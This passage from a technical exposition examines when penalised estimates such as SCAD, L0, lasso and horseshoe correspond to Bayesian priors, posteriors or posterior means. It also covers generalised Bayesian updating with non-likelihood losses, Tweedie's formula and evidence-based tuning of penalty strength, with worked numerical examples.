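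With more parameters than observations, the data cannot make the posterior under a SCAD penalty proper. Suppose an instrument measures only the sum of two unknown quantities, θ₁ + θ₂, and four readings average 3.0. With the same SCAD penalty on each quantity, the penalised loss has two equally good minima, (3, 0) and (0, 3). At a distant point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 3, such as (1003, −1000), the fit is just as good and both penalties are at their ceiling. The would-be posterior density there is 0.095 times its peak value, and it stays at that level however far along the line we go, so its integral is infinite. A penalised estimate exists, but there is no posterior, and so no posterior mean or probability that θ₁ exceeds θ₂. A lasso penalty would give a proper posterior here because it keeps growing along the line.

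The same thing happens whenever parameters outnumber observations, because the parameters can then change without changing any prediction, and a penalty that levels off stays bounded however large that change is. The global minimum also becomes harder to find. Fan and Lv show that a local minimum of SCAD-penalised least squares is the global one if the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n is at least 1/(a − 1), or 0.37 for a = 3.7. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the data constrain the least-constrained combination of coefficients. It is zero when parameters outnumber observations, so the guarantee does not apply.

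If the loss is not squared error, a penalised loss with only one parameter can have a minimum but no posterior. One example is the coin that landed heads three times out of three, with the same SCAD penalty, whose ceiling is 2.35, on the log-odds. At log-odds of zero (a fair coin), the penalised loss is 3 log 2, or 2.08. As the log-odds grow, the loss approaches zero and the penalised loss approaches 2.35. The minimum is therefore at a finite value, but exp(−penalised loss) stays above a positive constant as the log-odds grow, so its integral is infinite and there is again no posterior.

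### Truncating the prior to a box

No parameter is infinite in practice, so a statistician can defend an improper prior by restricting it to a large box. If θ must lie between −B and B, exp(−penalty) has finite area for every penalty that levels off. The restriction does not change a penalised estimate that lies inside the box, and it hardly changes a posterior that was already proper.

Other quantities depend heavily on B. The table shows this for the SCAD prior from the running example, first for a single parameter before any data are observed, and then for the two quantities whose sum averaged 3.0.

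| Box half-width B | Prior probability that ∣θ∣ < 1.85 | Posterior standard deviation of θ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5% | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 570 |

People use SCAD because they expect many coefficients to be zero or small. But in a wide box, the corresponding prior puts almost all its probability on large coefficients. When parameters outnumber observations, the posterior uncertainty about an individual coefficient depends almost entirely on the box size B. The evidence also depends on B, even with a single well-measured parameter, so it is useful for comparing models only if there is a real reason for the chosen width.

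### Counting the nonzero coefficients

Best-subset selection uses a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients, often called the L0 penalty. Suppose each nonzero coefficient adds 2 to the negative log posterior. For the four measurements, setting θ to zero adds 2ȳ² to the misfit, while setting it to ȳ adds 2 to the penalty. The estimate is therefore zero for sample means between −1 and 1, and equal to the sample mean outside that range.

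The implied prior density is exp(−2) everywhere except at θ = 0, where it is 1. Changing the density at a single point adds no area, so this prior is the same distribution as a flat one. The posterior is therefore the same Gaussian around ȳ, and the probability that θ equals zero is zero. But when the sample mean is 0.4, the posterior formula peaks at 0 under the L0 prior and at 0.4 under the flat prior. The L0 estimate thus depends on the value we give the density at one point, which has no effect on any posterior probability.

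Smoothing the count does not solve the problem. *Bayesian Feature Extraction using Gaussian and Diffused-gamma Priors for High Dimensional* (Frady, Dey and Mohammed, 2026) uses a penalty that, for a predictor scaled to length one, is proportional to θ²/(s² + θ²) and approaches the count as s shrinks to zero. This function also levels off, so using it directly as a log-prior gives a density with infinite mass. The penalty gives no exact zeros while s is positive, so Frady and colleagues add a separate selection procedure to obtain them.

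Meng points out that a Bayesian who expects some coefficients to be zero should give the value zero a positive prior probability. The usual choice is the spike-and-slab prior, in which each coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − w and otherwise comes from a Gaussian. Polson and Sokolov show that maximising its posterior jointly over which coefficients to include and their sizes gives a squared penalty plus log((1 − w)/w) for each included coefficient. With w = 0.1, the added term is log 9, or about 2.2, per included coefficient.

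Unlike the L0 formula, this prior gives a posterior probability that θ is exactly zero. Suppose that in the running example the prior puts probability one half on zero and spreads the other half over the usual Gaussian of variance 0.5. The posterior probability that θ is zero is then 58% for a sample mean of 0.4 and 8% for a sample mean of 1.5. Meng also shows that the posterior median is exactly zero whenever this probability is at least one half. The median is 0 in the first case and about 0.96 in the second.

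### The horseshoe's infinite peak

The horseshoe prior has the opposite defect, since it is proper but has no useful peak. *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models* describes its construction. Each θ is Gaussian with mean zero and a random standard deviation equal to the product of two scales, one specific to that parameter and one shared by all parameters. Both scales have half-Cauchy distributions, which are proper, so the prior for θ is proper too. Because very small scales are fairly common, the density of θ grows without limit near zero, but only about as fast as log(1/|θ|), which is slow enough to keep the area under it finite.

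The posterior keeps this infinite peak whatever the data, so the MAP estimate is by definition zero even if a thousand readings average 50.

The spike at zero is very narrow. Polson and Sokolov approximate the horseshoe penalty by −log log(1 + 2τ²/θ²), where τ is the shared scale. With τ = 1 and a sample mean of 3.0, the penalised loss has a local minimum of about 1.6 at θ = 2.85. Near zero the misfit is 18, so the total is lower there only if the penalty is below −16.4, which requires |θ| to be less than about 10 to the power of minus three million. An optimiser that starts near the data will return 2.85, and the posterior mean is also about 2.8. The formal MAP estimate is zero, but the region around it where the loss is below 1.6 holds practically none of the posterior probability.

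The plain logarithmic penalty also corresponds to a prior with an infinite peak at zero. When the penalty's coefficient is 1 or more, the area under that peak is infinite, so the posterior is improper however many observations there are.

### Losses without a likelihood

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a loss corresponds to a likelihood exactly when, up to a scale factor, it equals a negative log-likelihood plus a term that depends only on the data. A loss meets this condition if exp(−loss) has the same total over outcomes for every θ. It can also meet the condition when the total varies, provided that multiplying exp(−loss) by a factor that depends only on the data makes the total constant. For example, the total for the usual count loss, μ − y log μ, varies with μ, but multiplying exp(−loss) by 1/y! gives the Poisson distribution. For Bregman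 divergences, a class of losses that includes squared error, Frady and colleagues cite a general result that each one matches a distribution from the exponential family.

Squared error can fail to match a probability distribution when the noise variance is unknown, because the log σ term in the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is no longer a constant that can be dropped. McAlinn and Takanashi give the example of the loss Σy²/2σ² with σ as the unknown parameter. The area under exp(−y²/2σ²) is about 2.5 for σ = 1 and 5.0 for σ = 2, so no single constant normalises it for both.

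The hinge loss, which support vector machines use for classification, fails outright. The label y is +1 or −1, the model gives a score f, and the loss is max(0, 1 − yf). It is zero when the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. Adding exp(−loss) over the two labels gives:

| Score f | exp(−loss) for y = +1 | exp(−loss) for y = −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
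| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

No factor that depends only on the data can make the total constant across scores. Suppose we multiply the column for +1 by one constant and the column for −1 by another. For scores above 1, the first column is constant and the second keeps shrinking, so the total is constant only if the second factor is zero. For scores below −1, the same argument makes the first factor zero. Rescaling the loss does not help either. By contrast, the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yf)), gives a total of 1 at every score.

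Dividing by the total produces a likelihood, but it also adds the logarithm of the total to the hinge loss. This extra term is −0.31 at a score of 0 and +0.13 at a score of 1, so it favours scores near zero. Another repair keeps the hinge loss and adds a third possible outcome, a missing label. Dividing each entry by 1.14, the largest total, leaves 35% of the probability for missing labels at a score of 0, none at a score of 1, and about 12% at very large scores. The penalised estimate is then a MAP estimate, but only under the assumption that labels go missing in this odd pattern.

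Many losses for robust regression match no probability distribution for the same reason as SCAD. They level off for large residuals, so outliers cannot pull the fit far, but exp(−loss) then has an infinite integral over the possible outcomes. Jewson and Rossell (2021), in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models*, keep such losses and interpret them as relative probabilities, such as how much more probable one outcome is than a nearby one. These ratios do not require a finite total. Their selection criterion, the H-score, uses only this local information, and they prove that with enough data it picks the candidate closest to the true distribution, with closeness measured using the same kind of local information.

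### Updating beliefs with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that Bayesian updating does not need a likelihood. They start from a parameter defined by a loss function. For example, the median of a population is the value of θ that minimises the average of |θ − x|. A statistician can have prior beliefs about the median without a model of the whole population, and should update those beliefs when data arrive.

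They treat the choice of a posterior as a decision. Among all distributions over θ, the best one minimises the expected loss on the data plus a cost for moving away from the prior. They require that updating on one observation and then another gives the same result as updating on both together. This forces the cost to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the new density to the prior density. The solution is

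posterior ∝ exp(−loss) × prior

The generalised posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss), and it reduces to Bayes' rule when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. For any loss, its peak minimises the loss plus the negative log-prior. It is a valid distribution if its integral over θ is finite. The hinge loss meets this condition with any proper prior because the loss is never negative.

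The framework also covers information that no probability model could have generated. Bissiri and colleagues give the example of an expert who says that θ is close to 0, and suggest representing this statement by the loss wθ², with w > 0. This loss is a ridge penalty, but here it is treated as evidence, not as a prior.

McAlinn and Takanashi accept the formula but dispute that its output represents beliefs. The classical arguments for conditioning on data assume probabilities for the data, which a general loss does not provide. They treat the generalised posterior as a rule for choosing θ at random, and the prior as a default rule. If expected loss were the only criterion, the best rule would always choose the value with the smallest loss, so the spread of the posterior comes entirely from the penalty for departing from the default. They derive the Kullback–Leibler form of this penalty from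 the requirement that independent subproblems stay separate, and concede that this requirement is not compelling for dependent time series, ranking losses or networks.

The two sides of this disagreement interpret a posterior probability of 90% under the hinge loss differently. Bissiri and colleagues would treat it as a degree of belief about the best classifier. McAlinn and Takanashi would treat it as a weight in a decision rule, which gives no grounds for betting at those odds.

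### The undetermined scale of the objective

Multiplying a whole objective by a positive constant does not move its minimum, but it raises exp(−objective) to a power and so changes the posterior. The four usual ways of writing the ridge objective for the running example all have their minimum at θ = 1.0, but taking exp(−objective) for each gives four different posteriors.

| Objective | Standard deviation of θ | Probability that θ > 1.5 |
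|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors + 2θ² | 0.29 | 4% |
| Half the sum + θ² | 0.41 | 11% |
| Mean squared error + 0.5θ² | 0.58 | 19% |
| Half the mean + 0.25θ² | 0.82 | 27% |

Only the second row is the posterior for noise variance 1 and prior variance 0.5. Each other row is the posterior for a different pair of variances with the same ratio. The penalised estimate therefore does not determine the width of the posterior, which also depends on the noise variance.

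For classifiers, a likelihood fixes the scale of the loss. Doubling the cross-entropy loss squares the probabilities that a model gives to the labels. With two labels, the squares add up to 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and 0.82 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, so no constant factor can make them always add up to one, and the doubled loss does not correspond to a likelihood. The cold posteriors that some researchers use for neural networks involve a rescaling of this kind.

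A loss that matches no likelihood has no natural scale, so the analyst must choose a weight w to multiply it. This choice affects even the posterior's peak, because it changes the balance between loss and prior. Bissiri and colleagues offer several methods but recommend none in particular. The analyst can choose w so that posterior intervals agree with ordinary confidence intervals, or base it on a judgement of how many observations the prior is worth. Another method sets w so that, before any data arrive, the expected loss from one observation equals the expected loss from the prior, measured as the log ratio of the prior's peak density to its density at θ. For squared error and a zero-mean Gaussian prior, this gives w = 1/(2σ²), the value that Bayes' rule requires. With a flat prior, the expected prior loss is zero, so the method would give the data no weight, and Bissiri and colleagues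 advise against using it in that case.

*General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) sets the scale w from the data. Its method repeatedly reweights the observations at random and finds the θ that minimises the loss each time. It then chooses w so that, in large samples, the posterior carries as much information about θ as the distribution of these minimisers. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, this recovers the ordinary posterior. Jewson and Rossell instead use the H-score to estimate the scale together with the loss's other settings.

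## One penalised estimate, several Bayesian readings

When exp(−penalty) is a proper prior, the penalised estimate is the peak of the posterior under that prior. The same estimate may also be the posterior mean under a different prior. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, proved that with Gaussian noise the posterior mean under any prior minimises squared error plus some penalty. This penalty is generally not the negative log of the prior.

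### Tweedie's formula

Suppose a reading y equals θ plus Gaussian noise of known variance σ². The density of the reading, p(y), is the prior blurred by the noise:

p(y) = ∫ p(θ) p(y|θ) dθ

This is the evidence, viewed as a function of the data. Differentiating the Gaussian p(y|θ) with respect to y multiplies it by (θ − y)/σ². Averaging θ with weights p(θ) p(y|θ)/p(y) gives the posterior mean, so the slope of p(y) equals p(y) times (posterior mean − y)/σ². Rearranging gives

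posterior mean = y + σ² × slope of log p(y)

This is Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). It holds for any prior, including priors that put mass on single points, as Pritchard and Parhi point out in *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers* (2025). The prior enters only through p(y). Geneticists who measure many effects at once therefore estimate p(y) from the spread of the readings and correct the most extreme ones without specifying a prior, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes.

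Differentiating the formula once more shows that the slope of the posterior mean, as a function of y, is the posterior variance divided by σ². *Convergent Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Annealed Noise Levels* (2026) gives the version for many dimensions. The slope is positive unless the prior puts all its mass on one point. Outside that case, a larger reading gives a larger posterior mean, so each possible value m of the mean comes from exactly one reading, y(m).

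We can now build the penalty. Let its slope at m be y(m) − m. The penalised loss ½(y − θ)² + penalty(θ) then has slope

θ − y + y(θ) − θ = y(θ) − y

This is negative below the posterior mean for the reading y, zero at it and positive above it, so the posterior mean is the only minimum.

For a Gaussian prior, the recipe gives the ridge penalty. In the running example, the sample mean has noise variance 0.25 and the posterior mean is two thirds of the sample mean, so y(m) = 1.5m and the penalty slope is 0.5m. The penalised loss is ½(ȳ − θ)² + 0.25θ², which is the earlier ridge loss divided by 8. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) note in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators* that the penalty differs from the negative log-prior for every non-Gaussian prior.

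### A prior with two possible values

Suppose θ is either −1 or +1, with probability one half each, and the noise variance is 1. The posterior probability of +1 is eʸ/(eʸ + e⁻ʸ), and the posterior mean is tanh(y). Tweedie's formula gives the same mean, because p(y) is proportional to exp(−y²/2) cosh(y), whose logarithm has slope −y + tanh(y).

| Reading y | Probability that θ = +1 | Posterior mean | Most probable value |
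|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 98% | 0.96 | 1 |

To find the matching penalty, we invert tanh, which gives y(θ) = ½ log((1 + θ)/(1 − θ)), subtract θ and integrate:

penalty(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] − θ²/2

for θ between −1 and 1, and infinity outside. Minimising ½(0.5 − θ)² plus this penalty gives 0.46, the posterior mean for a reading of 0.5.

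Read as a prior, exp(−penalty) peaks at 0, where the true prior has no mass. It falls to only 82% of that height at −1 and +1, so it is nearly uniform over the interval. Under this second prior, 0.46 is the MAP estimate. The two priors give the same estimate for every value of y, but different probabilities. At y = 0.5, the probability that θ is positive is 73% under the two-point prior and about 61% under the second.

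The penalty also changes with the noise. If the instrument takes four readings, their average has noise variance 0.25, and the same construction gives a different implied prior. It now peaks near −1 and +1, where its density is 3.7 times as high as at 0. The statistician's belief about θ has not changed, so this "prior" cannot describe it. Liang, Wen and Lu (2026) report in *The Prior-Force Family of Implicit Denoiser Priors* that only Gaussian priors give a penalty that is the same at every noise level after division by the noise variance.

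This affects plug-and-play methods for image reconstruction, which take an optimiser for a penalised loss and replace its penalty step with a Gaussian denoiser, often a neural network. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates the posterior mean, so its implied penalty has the properties above. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the unknown is a point in the plane, and its prior has two tight clusters around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). An instrument measures the first coordinate as exactly 0. The prior density along the line of possible points is highest near second coordinates of −1 and +1, and MAP estimation picks one of those. Whenever the denoiser's noise variance is above about 0.045, its implied penalty selects the midpoint (0, 0), a very implausible signal whose density is less than a ten-thousandth of the maximum. The midpoint is still a good guess for squared error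 because it averages the two possibilities.

Posterior-mean denoisers can still be used to compute a MAP estimate. *MAP Estimation with Denoisers* (2025) proves that applying them repeatedly, with averaging and a suitable schedule of noise levels, converges to the MAP solution of the denoising problem if the prior is log-concave (its logarithm is concave) and sufficiently smooth.

### The lasso is the posterior mean of no prior

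Every posterior mean under Gaussian noise solves a penalised least-squares problem, but some penalised least-squares estimates are not the posterior mean under any prior. The lasso is the best-known case. In the running example, its estimate is zero for every sample mean between −0.5 and 0.5, so its slope there is zero. A posterior mean can have zero slope only if the posterior variance is zero, which requires a prior with all its mass on one point. The estimate would then be the same for every sample mean, unlike the lasso's.

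The lasso's estimate also has corners at −0.5 and 0.5, where its slope jumps between 0 and 1. A posterior mean under Gaussian noise cannot have corners. By Tweedie's formula, it equals y plus the noise variance times the derivative of log p(y), and p(y) has derivatives of every order because it is the prior convolved with a Gaussian.

With the Laplace prior from the running example (scale 0.5), the mode and the mean differ most when the sample mean is small.

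| Sample mean | Posterior mode (lasso) | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 3.0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, conclude that penalties that produce exact zeros are always suboptimal in mean squared error when the measurement matrix is invertible, but their theorem does not give the size of the loss. The posterior mean that has lower error than the lasso depends on the true distribution of the coefficients, which is usually unknown. It would also almost never be exactly zero, and many people use the lasso to get zeros.

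### Laplace-distributed coefficients are not sparse

The lasso can do badly even when the coefficients are drawn from a Laplace distribution, as Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011) show in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*. They call a distribution compressible if, in a long vector of independent draws, a small fraction of the entries accounts for almost all of the vector's size. By their formula, the largest 10% of Laplace draws account for about 60% of the sum of squares, compared with about 44% for Gaussian draws. The remaining 90% of Laplace entries are together too large to ignore.

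They then consider N unknowns and m noiseless measurements, each a random linear combination of the unknowns, with m smaller than N. Many vectors fit the measurements exactly, and least squares picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. They compare it with a sparse estimate that is given the positions of the largest entries in advance. For Laplace-distributed vectors, least squares still has the smaller error when m is less than about 15% of N. In this setting, least squares is the limit of MAP estimation under a Gaussian prior, and minimising the sum of absolute values is the limit under a Laplace prior. In that range of m, MAP estimation under the incorrect Gaussian prior therefore has a smaller error than MAP estimation under the true Laplace prior.

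Both estimates are poor with so few measurements, since the squared error of least squares is more than 85% of the vector's sum of squares. But the sparse estimate improves slowly as m grows. Even if the largest entries are known, m must exceed 70% of N before its squared error falls to a tenth of that sum.

By contrast, if a heavy-tailed distribution has infinite variance, minimising the sum of absolute values recovers the vector with a relative error that shrinks to zero as N grows, for any fixed ratio of m to N. Gribonval and colleagues found that such distributions fit the wavelet coefficients of natural images well when pooled across scales, though they acknowledge that real coefficients are not independent. This could explain why absolute-value penalties work for images without any Laplace prior.

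### Other noise and other measurements

Gribonval and Machart extend the 2011 theorem to correlated Gaussian noise and to observations that are linear combinations of several unknowns. When there are fewer observations than unknowns, many different penalties give the same posterior mean.

They also show, for direct readings, that the penalty is convex exactly when p(y) is log-concave. In the two-point example, p(y) is log-concave at noise variance 1, so the penalty is convex. At 0.25, p(y) has two humps, so the penalty is not convex. If p(y) is not log-concave, no convex penalty added to squared error can give the posterior mean. Using a convex penalty to make the minimum easy to find can therefore make the estimate less accurate.

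Gribonval and Nikolova show that, for a single unknown, the posterior mean under any prior minimises squared error plus a penalty if the readings are Poisson counts or the noise is log-concave, as Laplace noise is. Squared error in the loss therefore doesn't prove that the modeller assumed Gaussian noise. In one of their examples, the prior is Laplace with scale 1 and the noise is Laplace with scale 0.9. The MAP estimate minimises |y − θ| + 0.9|θ| and equals the reading y, but the posterior mean shrinks the reading and minimises squared error plus a smooth penalty. However, with several unknowns and independent Laplace noise on each reading, the posterior mean under some priors does not minimise any loss of this form.

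The MAP estimate under the prior exp(−penalty) can also minimise an expected cost under that same prior, just as the posterior mean minimises expected squared error. Gribonval and Nikolova describe a theorem by Burger and colleagues that shows this for smooth convex penalties that meet a mild growth condition. But the cost function contains the penalty itself, which Gribonval and Nikolova find unsatisfactory because it makes the goal of the estimate depend on the model of the data.

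### Regularising an invertible network

A small change to the regulariser used in training a neural network can change which Bayesian estimate the network gives. Heilenkötter (2025), in *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators*, studies networks that compute a function f with an exact inverse. Training fits f to the measurement process, which maps the unknown θ to the reading y, and the inverse then turns a new reading into an estimate of θ. If training minimises squared error alone, an unconstrained network learns the measurement process and nothing about the prior.

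Heilenkötter adds a reward for stretching the space around the training examples. Examples are most common where the prior density is high, so this brings in the prior. For a single unknown that the instrument measures directly, one version subtracts σ² times the slope of f from the loss. The best f is then

f(θ) = θ − σ² × slope of log p(θ)

Solving for the θ at which f(θ) equals the observed value is the same as setting the slope of the log posterior to zero, so the inverse network returns the MAP estimate. This is exact for strongly log-concave priors, but f may have no inverse for other priors.

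The second regulariser subtracts σ² times the logarithm of the slope. Heilenkötter argues that the inverse then resembles a smoothed posterior mean, and supports the analysis with tests on two-dimensional data. The resemblance is loose, as the running example shows. With its Gaussian prior and a sample mean of 1.5, the posterior mean and mode are both 1.0. The first regulariser also gives 1.0, but the second gives 1.10.

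### Inferring beliefs from a penalty

A penalty alone does not determine the modeller's prior because, as Gribonval and Machart point out, a Bayesian estimate depends on a loss function as well as a prior. In ridge regression the ambiguity is harmless, because the posterior mode and the posterior mean imply the same Gaussian prior. In the two-point example, someone who assumes MAP estimation would infer that the modeller's belief was nearly uniform between −1 and 1, while someone who assumes a posterior mean would infer that the modeller was certain θ is −1 or +1.

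Knowing that the estimate is a posterior mean may still not be enough to identify the prior in practice. Liang and colleagues show that substantially different priors can produce nearly identical penalties, so a small error in the penalty can lead to a large error in the inferred prior.

The modeller may also hold neither belief. Gribonval and Nikolova call it a misconception that using the lasso implies a belief in Laplace-distributed coefficients. People mostly choose it because it produces zeros, which is useful when they expect only a few coefficients to matter. One test is to simulate coefficients from the prior proportional to exp(−penalty) and ask the modeller whether they look plausible. Among 1,000 Laplace draws, the ten largest typically account for only about 16% of the sum of squares, so a modeller who expects ten real effects would reject that prior.

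## The evidence term and the choice of penalty strength

The estimates so far used a penalty strength that the statistician either fixed in advance or tuned by cross-validation. Bayes' rule can also be used to learn the penalty strength from the training data alone. This requires the evidence and the normalising constant of the prior, both of which the statistician could ignore when estimating θ.

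### Constants that stop being constant

With the prior variance written out, Bayes' rule for the parameters is

p(θ|D, τ²) = p(D|θ) p(θ|τ²) / p(D|τ²)

The evidence p(D|τ²) is the likelihood averaged over θ with weights given by the prior, so it is the same for every θ but changes with τ². It also changes with the form of the prior and with the model.

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation*, treats this as a second level of inference. The first level infers θ, and the second infers τ², with the evidence in place of the likelihood:

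p(τ²|D) ∝ p(D|τ²) p(τ²)

If the statistician considers all values of τ² equally plausible before seeing the data, the best value is the one with the highest evidence. Statisticians call this evidence maximisation, empirical Bayes or type-II maximum likelihood. A third level of inference compares whole models in the same way.

The prior's normalising constant also depends on τ². For a Gaussian prior it is 1/√(2πτ²) per parameter, so the negative log-prior contains ½ log τ² as well as θ²/2τ². For a Laplace prior of scale b, the extra term is log b. Polson and Scott (2011), in *The Bayesian Bridge*, give the constant for the penalties λΣ|θⱼ|^q with q between 0 and 1. With k parameters and a summed negative log-likelihood, the complete penalty is

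λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|^q − (k/q) log λ

plus a term that depends only on q and k. The same formula holds for ridge, where q is 2. Raising λ increases the first part and lowers the second.

All these constants matter when we compare forms of prior. For the four measurements, a Gaussian and a Laplace prior of variance 0.5 both give an estimate of 1.0. At that estimate, the penalised loss without the normalising constants is 1.5 for ridge (the Gaussian prior) and 2.5 for the lasso (the Laplace prior), which suggests that the data favour the Gaussian by a factor of e, or 2.7. Including the constants reduces the factor to 1.5, and averaging over θ instead of using only the peak reduces it to 1.26, so the data hardly distinguish the two priors.

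### Three objectives for the prior variance

Suppose the prior for the running example is Gaussian with an unknown variance τ². The noise variance is 1 and the sample mean is 1.5, so the bare penalised loss is

2(1.5 − θ)² + θ²/2τ²

and λ is 1/τ². If we minimise this over τ² as well as θ, the second term shrinks as τ² grows. The loss reaches zero in the limit, at λ = 0 and θ = 1.5. The same happens in any model, because a penalty can only raise the training objective. Choosing λ by minimising that objective therefore removes the penalty.

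Maximising the joint density of θ and τ² means including the prior's normalising constant:

2(1.5 − θ)² + θ²/2τ² + ½ log τ²

For a given θ, the best τ² is θ². Substituting it leaves 2(1.5 − θ)² + log|θ| + ½, which falls without limit as θ approaches zero. The joint density is therefore infinite at θ = 0 and τ² = 0, whatever the readings are. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives θ² − 1.5θ + 0.25 = 0, which has roots at 0.19 and 1.31. The second root is a local minimum, with τ² = 1.71. An optimiser that starts near the data will stop there, but only because the sample mean is large enough. For a sample mean between −1 and 1, the equation does not have two distinct roots and the optimiser goes to zero.

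The evidence avoids both problems. Before the data arrive, the sample mean is the sum of θ, with variance τ², and the noise, with variance 1/4. Up to a constant, the log evidence is therefore

−½ log(τ² + ¼) − 1.5²/2(τ² + ¼)

It is highest when τ² + ¼ equals 1.5², or 2.25. This gives τ² = 2, λ = 0.5 and an estimate of 1.33.

| Objective | τ² | λ | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare penalised loss | infinite | 0 | 1.50 |
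| Joint density, highest point | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Joint density, local peak | 1.71 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| Evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

The infinite spike in the joint density is too narrow to affect the evidence. Maximising the evidence can still give τ² = 0, but only when the sample mean is between −0.5 and 0.5, which noise alone could easily produce.

### Integrating out the wrong unknown

Evidence maximisation integrates over θ and then maximises over τ². In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay compares it with the opposite order, which integrates over τ² and then maximises over θ. The second method removes the unknown penalty strength exactly, but with a flat prior on log τ², it turns the Gaussian prior on a single parameter into one proportional to 1/|θ|. This prior has an infinite peak at zero and corresponds to the plain logarithmic penalty. In the running example, it gives the same local peak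 at 1.31 as joint maximisation.

In MacKay's example, an instrument with noise variance 1 measures an unknown property of four widgets as 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The property has a Gaussian prior, and the prior on that Gaussian's standard deviation is flat on a log scale between 0.1 and 10. Both methods work well here. Evidence maximisation gives λ = 0.124 and the other method gives 0.145, and both give an estimate of about 2.8 for the first widget.

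MacKay then adds four widgets that nobody has measured. They carry no information, so the estimates for the first four should not change. Evidence maximisation leaves those estimates unchanged. Under the other method, λ rises to 79.2, the estimate for the first widget falls to 0.04, and its error bar shrinks from 0.9 to 0.11. The peak is now in a region that holds little of the posterior probability, and the Gaussian approximation around it understates the uncertainty. The same can happen in any model with many parameters that the data barely determine, including neural networks.

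### The Laplace approximation

In the running example the evidence is an easy integral, but for most models it is not. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around its peak. Let h(θ) be the complete penalised loss, −log p(D|θ) − log p(θ|τ²), let θ̂ be its minimum, and let A be the matrix of its second derivatives there. The first derivatives are zero at the minimum, so near it

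h(θ) ≈ h(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀA(θ − θ̂)

The evidence is the integral of exp(−h). With this approximation, the integrand is a Gaussian curve of height exp(−h(θ̂)) and volume exp(−h(θ̂)) (2π)^(k/2) / √det A. Taking logarithms gives

log p(D|τ²) ≈ log p(D|θ̂) + log p(θ̂|τ²) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log det A

The first term measures the fit, the second is the log-prior at the estimate, and the last two describe the curvature of the peak. The formula is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. If we measure the log-likelihood relative to its maximum, the running example at τ² = 2 has a fit term of −0.06, a prior term of −1.71 and a curvature contribution of 0.17, for a total of −1.60. At τ² = 0.5, the total is −2.05.

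MacKay calls everything in the evidence except the fit the Occam factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. With a uniform prior, it is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, or the fraction of the prior range that is still plausible after seeing the data. A flexible model that fits only when its parameters take very precise values has a small Occam factor. In the running example at τ² = 2, the ratio of the posterior to the prior standard deviation is 0.47/1.41, or one third. The estimate is not at the centre of the prior, which contributes a further factor of 0.64, so the Occam factor is 0.21.

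### The effective number of parameters

Setting the derivative of the approximate log evidence with respect to 1/τ² to zero gives a simple update for the prior variance:

τ² = Σⱼ θ̂ⱼ² / γ, where γ = Σⱼ hⱼ / (hⱼ + 1/τ²)

Here hⱼ is the curvature of the data-fit loss in direction j, after rotating the parameters so that the directions are independent. Each term in γ is close to one if the data determine that direction and close to zero if the prior does. MacKay interprets γ as the number of well-determined parameters. Directions that the data leave undetermined add nothing to either sum, which is why the four unmeasured widgets made no difference.

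In the running example the curvature is 4, so γ is 4/4.5, or 0.89, at τ² = 2. The estimate depends on τ² and the update for τ² depends on the estimate, so we alternate between them. Starting from τ² = 0.5, the updates give 1.5, 1.93 and 1.99. Joint maximisation replaces γ with k in the update, which gives a smaller value, 1.71. MacKay compares the difference to dividing by n instead of n − 1 when estimating a variance. If the noise variance is also unknown, the evidence gives a similar formula for it, the sum of squared residuals divided by n − γ.

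MacKay considers the objection that this procedure picks the prior after seeing the data. He answers that the real prior is a mixture over all values of τ². The posterior is then also a mixture, weighted by how probable each τ² is given the data. Using only the best value is an approximation that works when most of the probability lies in a narrow range of τ². The standard deviation of log λ is roughly √(2/γ), which is small when the data determine many parameters. In the running example it is 1.5, so λ is uncertain by a factor of about 4.5 in either direction. With one parameter, the approximation understates the uncertainty.

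In his demonstration, MacKay fitted a curve with 60 basis functions. The evidence peaked at a penalty strength of 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation range from 1.3 to 5.0. Two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, gave less clearly defined optima.

### Centred and non-centred estimates

Dunlop, Helin and Stuart (2019), in *Hyperparameter Estimation in Bayesian MAP Estimation*, study the same choice for inverse problems, where the unknown is a whole function and the prior is Gaussian with adjustable settings. The centred method maximises the joint density of the unknown and the settings. The non-centred method first writes the unknown as a standard Gaussian variable multiplied by its prior scale. In the running example, this means θ = τξ, where ξ has variance 1, and the objective becomes

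2(1.5 − τξ)² + ½ξ²

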